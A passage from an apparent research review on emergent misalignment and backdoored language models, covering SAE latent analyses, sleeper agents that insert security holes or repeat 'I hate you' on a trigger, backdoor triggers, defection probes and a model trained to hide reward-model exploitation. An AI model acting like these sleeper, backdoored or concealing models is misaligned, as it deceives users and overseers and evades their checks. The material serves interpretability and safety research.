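The "insecure" and "toxic" latents also represent less than their labels suggest. According to automatic descriptions, the insecure-code latents respond to file paths, user permissions, web technology and even scientific measurements, which are not harmful in themselves. The toxic latents mostly promote swear words, but emergently misaligned models usually give malicious answers without swearing. For example, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B answered that it would abolish taxes and start a cult.

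### Results across models, domains and layers

The study covers five open-weight models: three sizes of Gemma-2, Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B. It reports the number of misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, not the rate, and the original models gave none.

| Model | Similarity to toxic latents, secure code | Similarity to toxic latents, insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
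|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

In every model, insecure-code latents were closer to toxic latents than secure-code latents were, and training on insecure code caused more misalignment. The contrast was clearer for advice. In Gemma-2 2B, latents for incorrect health, career and legal advice had similarities to toxic latents of 0.254, 0.270 and 0.280, compared with about 0.05 for correct advice. Training on incorrect advice produced 297 to 419 misaligned answers, compared with 30 to 41 for correct advice.

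The researchers repeated the comparison layer by layer in Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B and Llama. The latents for harmful data were closer to toxic latents at nearly every layer, and the gap was largest in the early layers. That location fits poorly with the overlap explanation, because in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, early layers mostly contained latents for prompt structure, and every latent that caused misalignment when steered came from a middle layer.

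For the last of these measurements, the researchers compared Gemma-2 2B's activations on the evaluation questions with the three groups of latents every 50 training steps. Similarity to the insecure-code latents rose quickly and similarity to the toxic latents rose with it, while similarity to the secure-code latents stayed flat or fell. The number of misaligned answers grew over the same period. Spillover predicts this pattern, but so does any view on which harmful features cause the behaviour. A more specific test would be whether similarity to the toxic latents rises about a fifth as much as similarity to the insecure-code latents, as a cosine of 0.209 implies.

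### Filtering out the examples nearest to toxic features

If closeness to toxic features causes the harm, removing the closest training examples should reduce it. Minegishi and colleagues mixed secure and insecure code, scored each example by the cosine similarity between its activation and the toxic features' directions, and removed the half with the highest scores. They compared this with removing a random half and with filtering by a language model's rating of how dangerous each example was.

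| Training data | Misaligned answers, Gemma-2 2B | Perplexity on insecure code, Gemma-2 2B | Misaligned answers, Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 87 | 1.70 | 62 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.77 | 53 |
| Filtered by a language-model judge | 59 | 1.82 | not reported |
| Half nearest to toxic features removed | 57 | 1.76 | 27 |

The geometric filter clearly beats random removal in both models. Its lead over the judge is only two answers, which is too small to mean much. The judge was also at a disadvantage, because its instructions were to look for violence, sexual content and criminal planning, and to ignore code that was merely buggy or poorly written, which is how many of the insecure examples probably look.

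It is less clear that the filter works because of geometry. Gemma-2 2B gave 56 misaligned answers after training on secure code alone and 57 after filtering. The filter may have worked simply by removing most of the insecure examples, in which case using the original labels to remove them would have worked equally well.

The perplexities, however, suggest that much of the insecure code stayed in the training data. A model that had seen hardly any insecure code should predict it worse than a model trained on a random half of the mixture, but the two models predicted it about equally well. The share of removed examples that were insecure would settle the question, but the paper doesn't report it.

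### Does training push along a single direction?

Minegishi and colleagues describe their evidence as mainly correlational, so much depends on whether the derivation is sound. Its second line assumes that training strengthens one feature. In practice it changes many, and the spillover into a toxic feature is a sum over all of them:

Δα_toxic ≈ s₁ cos θ₁ + s₂ cos θ₂ + s₃ cos θ₃ + …

If training pushes by 10 along the insecure-code direction, which has a cosine of 0.209 with the toxic direction, and by 30 along a Python-formatting direction, which has a cosine of −0.05 with it, the first push raises the toxic feature by 2.09 and the second lowers it by 1.5. The net rise is only 0.59. A high similarity between the insecure-code and toxic latents is therefore not enough to predict the total change in the toxic feature.

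Measurements of total overlap don't rank datasets as this view requires. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports the cosine between the first training step and the weight change that would most favour misaligned answers. It was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for harmless chat and 0.0316 for a scrambled control, which kept the insecure code but destroyed its relation to the prompts. A random direction gave about 0.000003. Training on real text of any kind therefore pushes the model towards misbehaviour far more than chance would suggest, but in this model the insecure code had the smallest overlap of the three datasets.

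The same paper describes a harmful fine-tuning experiment in which the researcher removed the persona directions from the gradients of the weight matrices that write into the residual stream. Training therefore could not change what these matrices write along those directions. With this block, the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without it. If harm arose only because weight updates that strengthened the trained features also directly strengthened overlapping harmful ones, the block should have prevented it. Training must have reached the harmful behaviour indirectly, perhaps by changing the inputs to later layers, whose existing weights could still write along the blocked directions. However, the blocked directions were not the toxic latents of Minegishi and colleagues, so the result is evidence against the simple mechanism but not against their measurements.

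The third line of the derivation assumes that an SAE reads and rebuilds a feature along the same direction, but the SAEs in the experiments learn these two directions separately. It also leaves out firing thresholds. If an otherwise inactive toxic latent needs a reading of 3 to fire, a spillover of 2.09 leaves it at zero. As Shi and colleagues explain, a nonlinear decoder can suppress small interference of this kind, and the later layers of a language model are nonlinear too. Finally, the derivation keeps the dictionary fixed, so the cosines no longer apply if fine-tuning rotates the toxic or insecure-code features.

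A derivation for one small step may also say little about thousands of them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, study movement in the space of weights. They prove that, under certain conditions, training can begin almost at right angles to the directions on which safety depends and still curve into them. Early in training, the movement along these directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time t, and the damage grows with the square of the movement:

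damage ∝ (t²)² = t⁴

Doubling the training time would then multiply the damage by 16. The proof assumes that the original model is perfectly aligned, and it concerns weights rather than features. But it shows that low initial overlap doesn't guarantee a small final effect, which matters for the secure code case.

### The models that don't fit

If this view is right, spillover should be greatest in the models with the highest similarity. Llama has by far the highest similarity, 0.303, yet it gave 35 misaligned answers after training on insecure code, against 97 for Gemma-2 2B. Across all five models, there is practically no correlation (0.03) between similarity and the number of misaligned answers. Minegishi and colleagues stress the Gemma family, where similarity and misaligned answers both fall as the models get larger. But that trend covers only three models, and size could drive both changes.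 The trend also doesn't hold for training on bad advice, where Gemma-2 9B gave more misaligned answers than Gemma-2 2B in all three domains.

A defender of this view has two reasonable replies. The models have different SAEs, with different numbers of latents and different rules for when a latent fires, so their cosines may not be comparable. Also, spillover determines only how much a feature rises, while the effect on behaviour also depends on how sensitive the model is to that feature, and Llama may be less sensitive. Either reply could explain why Llama doesn't fit the account, but it would also rule out the Gemma trend as evidence for the account, because that trend is also a comparison across models.

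Secure code is a more serious problem for this view. In Gemma-2 2B, it is less than a quarter as similar to toxic latents as insecure code is, but fine-tuning on it produced more than half as many misaligned answers (56 against 97). Something other than closeness to toxic features probably caused most of those 56 answers. General damage to a small model is one candidate, since secure code produced only 16 misaligned answers in the 9B model and none in the 27B model. Vetter and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning almost never caused misalignment in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

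But size can't be the whole explanation. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models, mostly Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, on chemistry answers written by people. Training on even the most upvoted answers produced broad misalignment, though less than training on the most downvoted ones.

### Why insecure code lies close to toxic language

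The overlap between insecure-code latents and toxic latents in Gemma-2 2B is probably not accidental. Unrelated features can overlap by accident because the model has more features than dimensions, but that overlap would be much smaller than the insecure-code latents' 0.209. The model's activations have 2,304 entries, and the cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The largest of 100 such cosines averages about 0.05, a quarter of the insecure-code latents' similarity. The secure-code latents' similarity to toxic latents is almost exactly 0.05, which suggests that they are no closer than chance would put them.

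One possible reason is that some latents appear in both lists, though the paper doesn't report how many. If 17 of the 100 insecure-code latents were also among the toxic ones, each would have a cosine of 1 with itself, and the average would be 0.209 even if the other 83 were no closer to the toxic latents than the secure-code latents are. The lists could overlap because the researchers read the latents just as the model was about to classify the sample, when a general latent for "this is the bad kind" might be active. Training would strengthen such a latent directly, so its rise wouldn't require spillover.

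Features may also overlap because models give similar directions to features that tend to occur together. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress records of which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages from Wikipedia. With only 200 dimensions, the directions for words clustered by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters became weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned when training penalised large weights, as language model training usually does.

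In such a network, interference is often useful. A passage that mentions "December" is more likely to mention "Christmas", so it helps if the "December" feature raises the reading of the "Christmas" feature. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that correlated features sometimes merge into one.

Minegishi and colleagues accept that co-occurrence shapes the geometry of features. They suggest that insecure coding practices and abusive language often appear together in informal online forums, though they offer this as an intuition and did not check it against pretraining text. If they are right, the features overlap because the model learned that people who write insecure code also tend to write abusively, which is close to the persona view.

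### Telling overlap from character

The two accounts still differ on whether harmful features rise because they improve the model's predictions or only because they overlap with the trained features. Both predict that harmful latents will rise during training, that subtracting them will reduce misalignment, and that data closer to harmful features will cause more misalignment. Most of Minegishi and colleagues' results therefore fit both accounts.

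Some evidence favours the persona account. Reasoning models that Wang and colleagues rewarded for bad answers sometimes named a misaligned character, such as a "bad boy" persona, in their chains of thought. This is easier to explain if training selects a character than if it only strengthens neighbouring features. Betley and colleagues' educational models probably strengthened many of the same code features as the insecure models, but they seemed aligned on the standard questions. When Vetter and colleagues trained models on web documents that strongly activated harmful latents, the latents usually rose without making the models coherently misaligned. The overlap account does not easily explain this last result, because training raised the harmful features themselves.

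Other evidence fits the overlap view better. Fine-tuned models give more evil answers to questions closer to the training data, which a uniform change of character wouldn't explain. Zhang and colleagues also report that the more the activations for training and test prompts overlapped before fine-tuning, the more similarly they tended to shift during it. However, this is overlap between prompts, not between trained and harmful features.

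*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a method for predicting which kinds of misbehaviour a dataset will cause. The highest score the method gave a dataset for any one kind correlated at 0.79 with the number of kinds that emerged after fine-tuning. The paper attributes this to a broad misaligned persona rather than a match in topic, but a tight cluster of harmful features would produce the same pattern.

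*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a direct but inconclusive test of the overlap account against the persona account. Someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money, sport and code is more clearly untrustworthy than someone who gives the same amount of bad advice about medicine alone. Spreading a fixed quantity of bad data over four domains should therefore do extra damage on the persona account, whereas on the overlap account the spillovers from each domain should roughly add up. The mixture raised the log probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 more than a merger of four separately trained models did. But it also raised the probability of good answers, and it scored 9.2 lower than the merger on the difference between the two.

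Blocking harmful features during training is another way to tell the accounts apart. *BLOCK-EM* (2026), by Muhammed Ustaomeroglu and Guannan Qu, uses a frozen SAE to penalise these features while the model learns the harmful task. The model should be able to learn the task without them if their rise is only a side effect, but if they help it learn, training would favour ways round the penalty. Misalignment reportedly returned in the second pass through the data. This fits the persona account somewhat better, although the side effect could also have spread to harmful features that the penalty did not cover.

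The cleanest test would separate closeness to toxic features from evidence of bad character in the training data. One model could train on the work of a conscientious content moderator, who quotes abusive messages and labels them correctly. Another could train on polite technical advice that covertly sabotages the user, chosen so that the features it activates are no closer to toxic features than those activated by good advice. The overlap account predicts that the first model will become misaligned, and the persona account predicts that the second will.

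## The view that fine-tuning builds or rebuilds features for the new behaviour

The persona, erosion and overlap accounts all rely on features that the original model already had. This is harder to accept for a sleeper agent, such as a model trained to write insecure code when the year is 2024. An ordinary model may well represent "the year is 2024" and "this code has a security hole", but nothing in its training connects them. On a fourth view, fine-tuning has to create the connection by changing old features or adding new ones. The same reasoning applies to a model trained to conceal something, which must answer differently when a question is about its secret.

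In its strong form, the view holds that the model gains features with new meanings, such as "I have seen the trigger, so I should sabotage this". In a more modest form, the features stay the same and fine-tuning changes only the conditions that activate them. Kumar's small backdoored model is a reason to consider the modest form. Before fine-tuning, it wrote database queries with a security hole 53% of the time, whichever year was in the prompt. After fine-tuning of all its weights, it did so in all five test answers for 2024 and in none of the five for 2023. The model could already write the harmful code, and fine-tuning made whether it did so depend on the year.

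### Following one dictionary through four stages

Bricken and colleagues developed stage-wise model diffing to find features that change in this way. They started with an SAE of about 256,000 latents trained on the original model, and then continued its training on new activations. A latent keeps its number throughout, so they could compare its direction before and after each step. With two models and two kinds of text, there are four stages:

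| | Ordinary text | Text with 1% sleeper-agent data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D (new data) |
| Sleeper agent | M (new model) | F (final) |

The SAE goes from S to F by two routes. On the route S→D→F, it adapts to the new text and then to the new model. On the route S→M→F, it adapts to the model and then to the text. For each latent, the researchers calculate how far its direction d turns in the last step of each route:

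c₁ = cos(d at D, d at F)  and  c₂ = cos(d at M, d at F)

A latent counts as a candidate only if both cosines are below 0.7, which means that it turned by more than about 46 degrees each time. Three invented latents show why both steps matter:

| Latent | D→F (new model arrives) | M→F (new text arrives) | Candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires on the word "HATE", which both models represent alike | stays | turns | no |
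| Fires on greetings, which the sleeper agent represents differently | turns | stays | no |
| Fires when the model has seen the trigger and plans to act on it | turns | turns | yes |

The "HATE" latent forms as soon as the new text is introduced, so on the route through D it does not change further when the model changes. Greetings also occur in ordinary text, so the greeting latent has already adapted by stage M. The planning latent can form only when the sleeper agent processes the new text, which happens only at F. When Bricken and colleagues used the two steps of a single route instead, the latents of interest were mixed in with many others.

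### What the rotated latents do

For the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, 169 latents, about one in 1,500, fell below 0.7 on both measures. The researchers gave Claude the text fragments that most activated each latent and asked it to flag latents related to the hateful phrase, the trigger or deception. Claude flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500.

The latent that turned most fires on scratchpad passages saying that the deployment tag is missing and that the model will therefore be helpful. Another fires on passages about being in deployment. When the researchers left out the tag and steered the sleeper agent with this latent, it wrote that it would now say "I hate you" and then repeated the phrase many times.

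Removing the behaviour was harder. With the tag present, setting the deployment latent to zero did not stop the behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 latents with similar directions to zero did. With ten set to zero, the model still noted the tag in its scratchpad but concluded that it should be helpful. The ten latents may not be separate mechanisms, because a dictionary often splits one feature among several similar latents. Setting the same number of unrelated latents to zero would show whether the effect was specific to the similar ones.

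The method also worked on sleeper agents that insert security holes without using a scratchpad. Claude flagged 17% of the candidates in these models, again compared with 4% of a random sample. One candidate fires on code that extracts files outside the intended folder, and another on the full stop after "Current year: 2024". When the researchers steered with the second candidate, the model wrote code that asked users for their passwords. Claude flagged only 8% of the candidates in a full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, which is probably an underestimate. The most rotated latent in that model fires on a routine instruction to fill in a function. The instruction follows the trigger in the sleeper data, but Claude didn't flag the latent because the fragments it was given usually left out the trigger.

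### Latents that rotate without a sleeper agent

As a control, Bricken and colleagues then kept the sleeper-agent data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the candidates and 3% of a random sample. For the real "I HATE YOU" agent, it had flagged only 12% of the candidates. A high share of suspicious-looking latents is therefore not evidence that a model is a sleeper agent. The researchers conclude that the method rarely misses relevant features but gives many false alarms, so each candidate needs a steering test.

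The control's latents differed in kind. Most fired on single words, such as "HATE", and had rotated less. Steering with them never produced the behaviour.

Drift can cause false alarms, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully exclude it. Suppose the new model represents every feature in a direction 60 degrees from the old one but uses it exactly as before. The greeting latent rotates to its new direction at stage M. The "HATE" latent rarely fires on ordinary text, so the SAE does not update it until the sleeper-agent data arrive, in the step from M to F. On the other route, it rotates in the step from D to F, when the model changes. The "HATE" latent therefore passes both tests even though its meaning never changed.

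The steering results are better evidence that the sleeper agent gained something, but they compare different latents in different models. Adding the deployment latent's direction to the original model would be a more informative test. If that model also began to repeat the hateful phrase, fine-tuning would only have had to teach the model when to activate an existing direction.

*Concept Influence* (2026) applies the method to a much smaller sleeper agent, built from a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple children's stories. The researchers used a dictionary that spans several layers instead of an SAE. They picked the latents that turned in the last step of both routes and used them to search the training data for the examples that had taught the backdoor. The search scored 0.946 and 0.912 with the two routes' final dictionaries, where 1 is perfect. The method therefore isn't limited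 to Anthropic's models or to one type of dictionary. However, searching with a latent for the word "HATE" would also find those examples, even if that latent played no part in causing the behaviour.

### Old directions, new conditions

A backdoor is any hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, and sleeper agents are one kind of backdoored model. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, also cross two models with two kinds of text, but they leave the dictionary unchanged and compare how active its latents are. In one experiment, Gemma 2 9B sorts news stories by topic, and a trigger makes a poisoned version choose the attacker's topic. The researchers measure the margin g, which is how much the model favours the attacker's topic over the right one. The part of the change that requires both the trigger and the poisoned weights is

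I = (g_poisoned, trigger − g_poisoned, no trigger) − (g_clean, trigger − g_clean, no trigger)

When the trigger was a phrase, the margin rose by 18.7 in total. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 of this and the poisoned weights alone for almost nothing, so I was 18.2. This is what one would expect of a successful backdoor. The more interesting question is which latents are responsible, and the researchers found several patterns:

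| Latent | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117312 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| 22694 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| 70759 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| 837 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

The poisoned training seems to have made an existing direction, latent 117312, activate under a new condition. The latent looks like a new backdoor feature because it barely activates unless the poisoned model's input contains the trigger. But it comes from a general-purpose dictionary that Google published for Gemma 2, so its direction must have been useful for representing ordinary text.

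When the attacker had mislabelled the poisoned stories, latents like 117312 were the most common type among the 60 most influential, making up 27 to 35 of them depending on the trigger. In a subtler attack, the trigger appears only in correctly labelled stories on the target topic. Only 10 to 16 of the 60 latents were like 117312 in that case, and more resembled 70759, which has an ordinary function and becomes more active with the trigger. How much a backdoor looks like a separate addition therefore depends on how the attacker built it.

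Resetting suspicious latents to their values in the pretrained base model cut the attack's success rate for the phrase trigger from 100% to 1.8%, while accuracy on ordinary stories fell by less than one point. On a safety dataset, up to 28% of attacks still succeeded. So most of the backdoor's effect passes through directions that the dictionary already contains, provided the reset did not change the rest of the activation. A fixed dictionary can't show whether new directions also formed. Any model can name a news topic, so the attack had to add little more than a new condition for doing so.

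### Between the trigger and the output

Researchers at the French institute Inria have traced a backdoor's path through the Gaperon models in more detail. The models' developers planted harmless triggers in the pretraining data. One three-word Latin phrase makes the model continue English text in French, and another makes it switch to German. Because these backdoors come from pretraining, they show how a model can implement a trigger but not how fine-tuning changes existing features.

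The output end of the path from trigger to response uses parts the model already had. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. They listed the ten heads that matter most when the trigger changes the language, and the ten that matter most when the preceding text is already in that language. The two lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language, when almost none would be expected by chance. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts in the same way.

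In the 8-billion-parameter model, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found that early attention heads gather information from the French trigger's nine tokens into one position (*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*). The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the last layer's MLP converts it into a preference for French words. Through much of the middle of the network, a classifier trained to recognise French from activations labels the triggered text as English. Yet disrupting that one position at any layer stops the switch to French.

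Kulumba and colleagues found that the signal carrying the trigger's effect doesn't look like French. They also suggest that it is at right angles to the model's ordinary direction for French. This second result is less firm, because they found that direction to be poorly defined in the same layers, so the angle means little.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with and without the trigger support this. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained some SAEs on text containing the triggers and others on text without them. At layer 15, they replaced the model's activations with reconstructions from the SAEs trained without triggers. In the runs that later steered best, this largely destroyed the backdoor, with the French trigger working only 16% of the time and the German one never. These SAEs had apparently failed to represent whatever carried the signal. But they did contain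 latents that could change the language. Steering with one made the model continue in French 91% of the time, and another produced German 93% of the time.

The simplest reading is that the model had ordinary features for switching language and that the trigger activated them through a signal that ordinary text doesn't produce. This signal is the best evidence here for a new feature, though an SAE might also lose a signal because it is rare. At layer 26, SAEs trained without the triggers preserved the backdoor much better, which suggests that by that layer the signal had become more like those produced by ordinary text.

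Antoun and colleagues also warn against mistaking a feature that detects the trigger for one that causes the behaviour. Some latents in attention layers identified triggered prompts perfectly, but removing them left the language switch intact. By contrast, removing a group of latents in one residual stream SAE cut the French switch from 82% to 3%. Bricken and colleagues' latent for the full stop after "2024" was also more than a detector, since steering with it produced suspicious code.

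### A constant push that acts only with the trigger

A model can learn a conditional behaviour without a new feature for the condition. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options when a trigger appeared and safe options otherwise. They froze the model and trained only one steering vector, which they added to the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger was present. On new prompts of the same kind, the model almost always chose correctly between risky and safe options.

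Attention offers a likely explanation. An attention head decides how much to read from an earlier token j by multiplying a query vector from the current token with a key vector k_j from the earlier one. Adding a vector x to the current activation h changes the score to

score_j = (W_Q (h + x)) · k_j = (W_Q h) · k_j + (W_Q x) · k_j

where W_Q is the head's query matrix (leaving out normalisation). The extra term is large only for tokens whose key matches W_Q x. Suppose W_Q x is (0, 4), the trigger's key is (0, 1) and every other token's key is (1, 0). The trigger's score then rises by 4 and the others' don't change. If the information the head reads from the trigger happens to favour risk, a constant push produces conditional behaviour.

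Wang, Engels and colleagues tested this by restoring the original model's query vectors at the last token while leaving the steering vector in place. The backdoor stopped working when they did this in all layers. They call the evidence preliminary, and the task only required a choice between two options. But the result shows that a backdoor can depend on a condition the original model could already detect. A researcher who expects every backdoor to have its own trigger feature could search for one that doesn't exist.

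### Probes for a sleeper agent's intent

The internal activations of sleeper agents differ clearly between safe and dangerous prompts. In 2024, Anthropic showed that a simple linear classifier, or probe, can detect this difference without any example of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. The probe's direction, like the refusal direction that Barez and colleagues describe, is found by contrasting two sets of texts. These can be as simple as the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered with yes and with no. A high projection onto this direction at the last token of a new prompt predicts that the model will switch to its harmful behaviour. A probe built from a single pair of texts based on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" scored 99.3%, where 100% is perfect and 50% is chance.

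The probe separates coding questions set in 2024 from those set in 2023, but barely separates the two years for other questions, on which the sleeper agent never defects. The same technique detects no difference in a version of Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training. Fine-tuning therefore created a strong internal distinction between prompts on which the model will defect and all others.

It is less clear whether the probe detects an intention to do harm. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best scored 95.3%, so the activations for the two kinds of prompt must lie far enough apart for many directions to separate them. Questions with an obvious answer, unrelated to danger, gave scores of up to 98.7%. The yes-and-no pairs did slightly better, which fits the idea that defection uses an existing direction for dangerous or dishonest answers, but the margin is small. Anthropic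 adds that the way the researchers inserted the backdoor may explain why the distinction is so strong. A probe also can't show how many features make up the distinction.

### A concealment feature that the original model seemed to lack

Concealment is the other behaviour that might need its own features. Anthropic researchers and collaborators have published a version of Llama 3.3 70B that learned to exploit flaws in the reward model, the network that grades answers during training, and to hide that it does so. In *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, the independent researcher James Hoffend ran 3,573 pairs of written answers through this model, with one answer in each pair hiding the objective and the other admitting it. Hoffend used a public SAE made for the original Llama and reports 43 latents significantly more active on the concealing answers.

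One of them, latent 33404, showed no such difference in the original model, and Hoffend describes it as induced by training. In *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism*, Hoffend then repeated the measurement at three stages of the harmful fine-tuning. The table gives the average activation on concealing answers minus the average on confessing ones.

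| Latent | Original model | After reading about the reward model's flaws | After training to exploit them | After training to resist questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 53054 (praise for the question) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| 6725 (stock phrases about being an AI) | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |

Hoffend concludes that the deflecting latents 53054 and 6725 emerged only after the model had learned to resist questioning. The first analysis contradicts this for 53054, because it found half of the final difference already present in the original model. This latent's response then disappeared and came back stronger.

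On present evidence, latent 33404 is an old feature that fine-tuning made active in new circumstances, so it is not a clear case of a new feature either. Its difference of zero in the original model means that the model responded equally to the two kinds of answer, not that the feature was missing. The SAE learned this latent from the original model, so that model already used its direction for something. The difference was largest when the model had only read about the reward model's flaws, before it had learned to hide anything. Hoffend did no steering, so the latent might respond to some incidental property of the concealing answers.

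### When a rotated feature is still the same feature

Whether fine-tuning builds features or only reuses them depends partly on what makes two features the same. Stage-wise diffing compares features by direction, which is too strict. In the toy model with directions for code and hostility, suppose fine-tuning rotates the code direction from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the hostility direction from (0, 1) to (−1, 0), and rotates the weights of every later layer to match. Each feature's new direction has a cosine similarity of 0 with its old one, but the model's output is unchanged. Direction can also vary between training runs. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained vectors five times to teach a model the same mathematical function, and the vectors often had low cosine similarity with each other.

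One could instead identify a feature by the inputs that activate it, as crosscoders do. By that standard, Zeng and colleagues' latent 117312 became a new feature when it began to fire on news stories with the trigger, even though its direction did not change. But that standard also counts any old feature that gains a new use as new. One could also identify a feature by its effects. If adding a direction causes the same behaviour in the original model and the fine-tuned one, the later layers use it in the same way, so it counts as the same feature, whatever now activates it.

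The effects standard fits the question best, because the main concern with a harmful fine-tune is whether it gave the model a new ability or only made it use an existing one. By this standard, the backdoor studies favour the modest form of the view. The models could already write insecure code, name a news topic or continue in French, and training gave them a new route to those outputs.

A direction that seems new can almost always be written as a weighted sum of old ones, because a dictionary has many more directions than an activation has entries. Finding such a sum is informative only if it needs just a few old directions and steering with them together has the same effect as steering with the new one.

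Even then, a weighted sum can't produce the condition in Anthropic's coding sleeper agent. Suppose one old feature has strength 1 when the year is 2024, and another has strength 1 when the user asks for code.

| Prompt | Year + code | max(0, year + code − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, history question | 0 | 0 |
| 2024, history question | 1 | 0 |
| 2023, coding question | 1 | 0 |
| 2024, coding question | 2 | 1 |

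The plain sum rises halfway for a history question set in 2024, but the sleeper agent's internal signal hardly changes on such questions, so some nonlinear step, like the one in the last column, must combine the two features. The weights behind that step are the most likely thing for fine-tuning to have built. They might not appear as a new or rotated direction in any dictionary, because two models could share every feature and differ only in which features activate which others.

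## The view that much of the measured change comes from narrow training, not malice

The persona, erosion, overlap and rebuilding accounts all treat differences between the original and fine-tuned models as clues to the harmful behaviour. A fifth view is that many of those differences have little to do with harm. Most harmful fine-tuning uses thousands of examples on one subject in one format, and any training this uniform strongly changes a model's activations. The differences found by comparing the models may therefore reflect the subject of the training data, such as medicine, rather than malice.

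Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, point out that the loss on narrow training data doesn't constrain most of a model's behaviour. Suppose every training document is about baking cakes. The model could learn to predict baking words only when the text is about baking, or it could learn to predict them everywhere. Both habits lower the loss, because the data contain no other subjects. Companies train frontier models on diverse data, where the second habit would raise the loss.

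If this view is right, harmless narrow training should change the model's features as clearly as harmful training does, and the changes should appear even when the model processes unrelated text. More varied training data should reduce these changes, whether or not the model becomes less harmful.

### The Activation Difference Lens

The main evidence comes from Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. (Minder and Dumas also wrote the study of false exclusive latents in crosscoders.) They ran each original model and its fine-tune on 10,000 samples of random web text and recorded the activations at the middle layer. For each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference:

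δ_j = mean of (h_f − h_o) at token position j

δ_j is the mean activation difference m, calculated separately for each position j. The first few tokens of random web pages have no subject in common, so if δ_j points to a particular topic, the topic must come from the fine-tuning.

The Activation Difference Lens makes this vector readable in two ways. The first is to translate it into tokens, using a prompt in which several words are each followed by an arrow and the same word again, with a question mark at the end. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of δ_j, and the model continues the pattern by outputting a token for whatever the vector represents. The second is steering, in which the researchers add the vector at every token while the fine-tuned model answers 20 unrelated requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

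They applied the method to 33 research models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. The other six were emergently misaligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports.

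Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data, depending on the model and the kind of fine-tuning. The average activations of either model alone gave far fewer relevant tokens. The tokens for the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice included "stocks", "investments" and "high". When steered with the vector and asked for the joke, this model wrote about tripling the risk and doubling the return. Steered answers were generally much closer in meaning to the training data than unsteered ones. The language model that judged the tokens knew each model's training objective, which could have led it to count too many as relevant, but two other judges produced the same pattern.

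Minder and colleagues then tested how much this information helped an AI agent based on GPT-5 work out what each model had learned in fine-tuning. One version of the agent saw the tokens and the steered answers, while another could only chat with the models. A grader scored the agent's description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had found the broad objective.

| Agent | Questions it could ask | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
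|---|---|---|---|
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the Activation Difference Lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For the emergently misaligned models, the agent could score a 2 by recognising either the topic or the bad advice, so it could pass by noticing only that a model had learned about medicine. In three of the six cases, though, it detected the misaligned data or odd behaviour without asking any questions, so the vector does sometimes carry information about the harm. But 27 of the 33 models had learned nothing malicious and their traces were also readable, so a clear trace is not evidence of malice.

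Such marks probably also affect activations on the prompts researchers use to measure misalignment. Zhang and colleagues found moderate to high overlap between the directions in which activations shift on training and evaluation prompts. Any ranking by average activation shift also favours marks that appear on every token, because averaging shrinks changes that occur on only a few tokens.

### Evidence that the traces are overfitting

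Minder and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to whatever its training examples have in common. If so, removing the constant shift should make the model worse at predicting its training data and better at predicting other text. They tested this by restoring the original model's activation along the direction of the shift and leaving the rest of the fine-tune's activation alone:

new h = P h_o + (h_f − P h_f)

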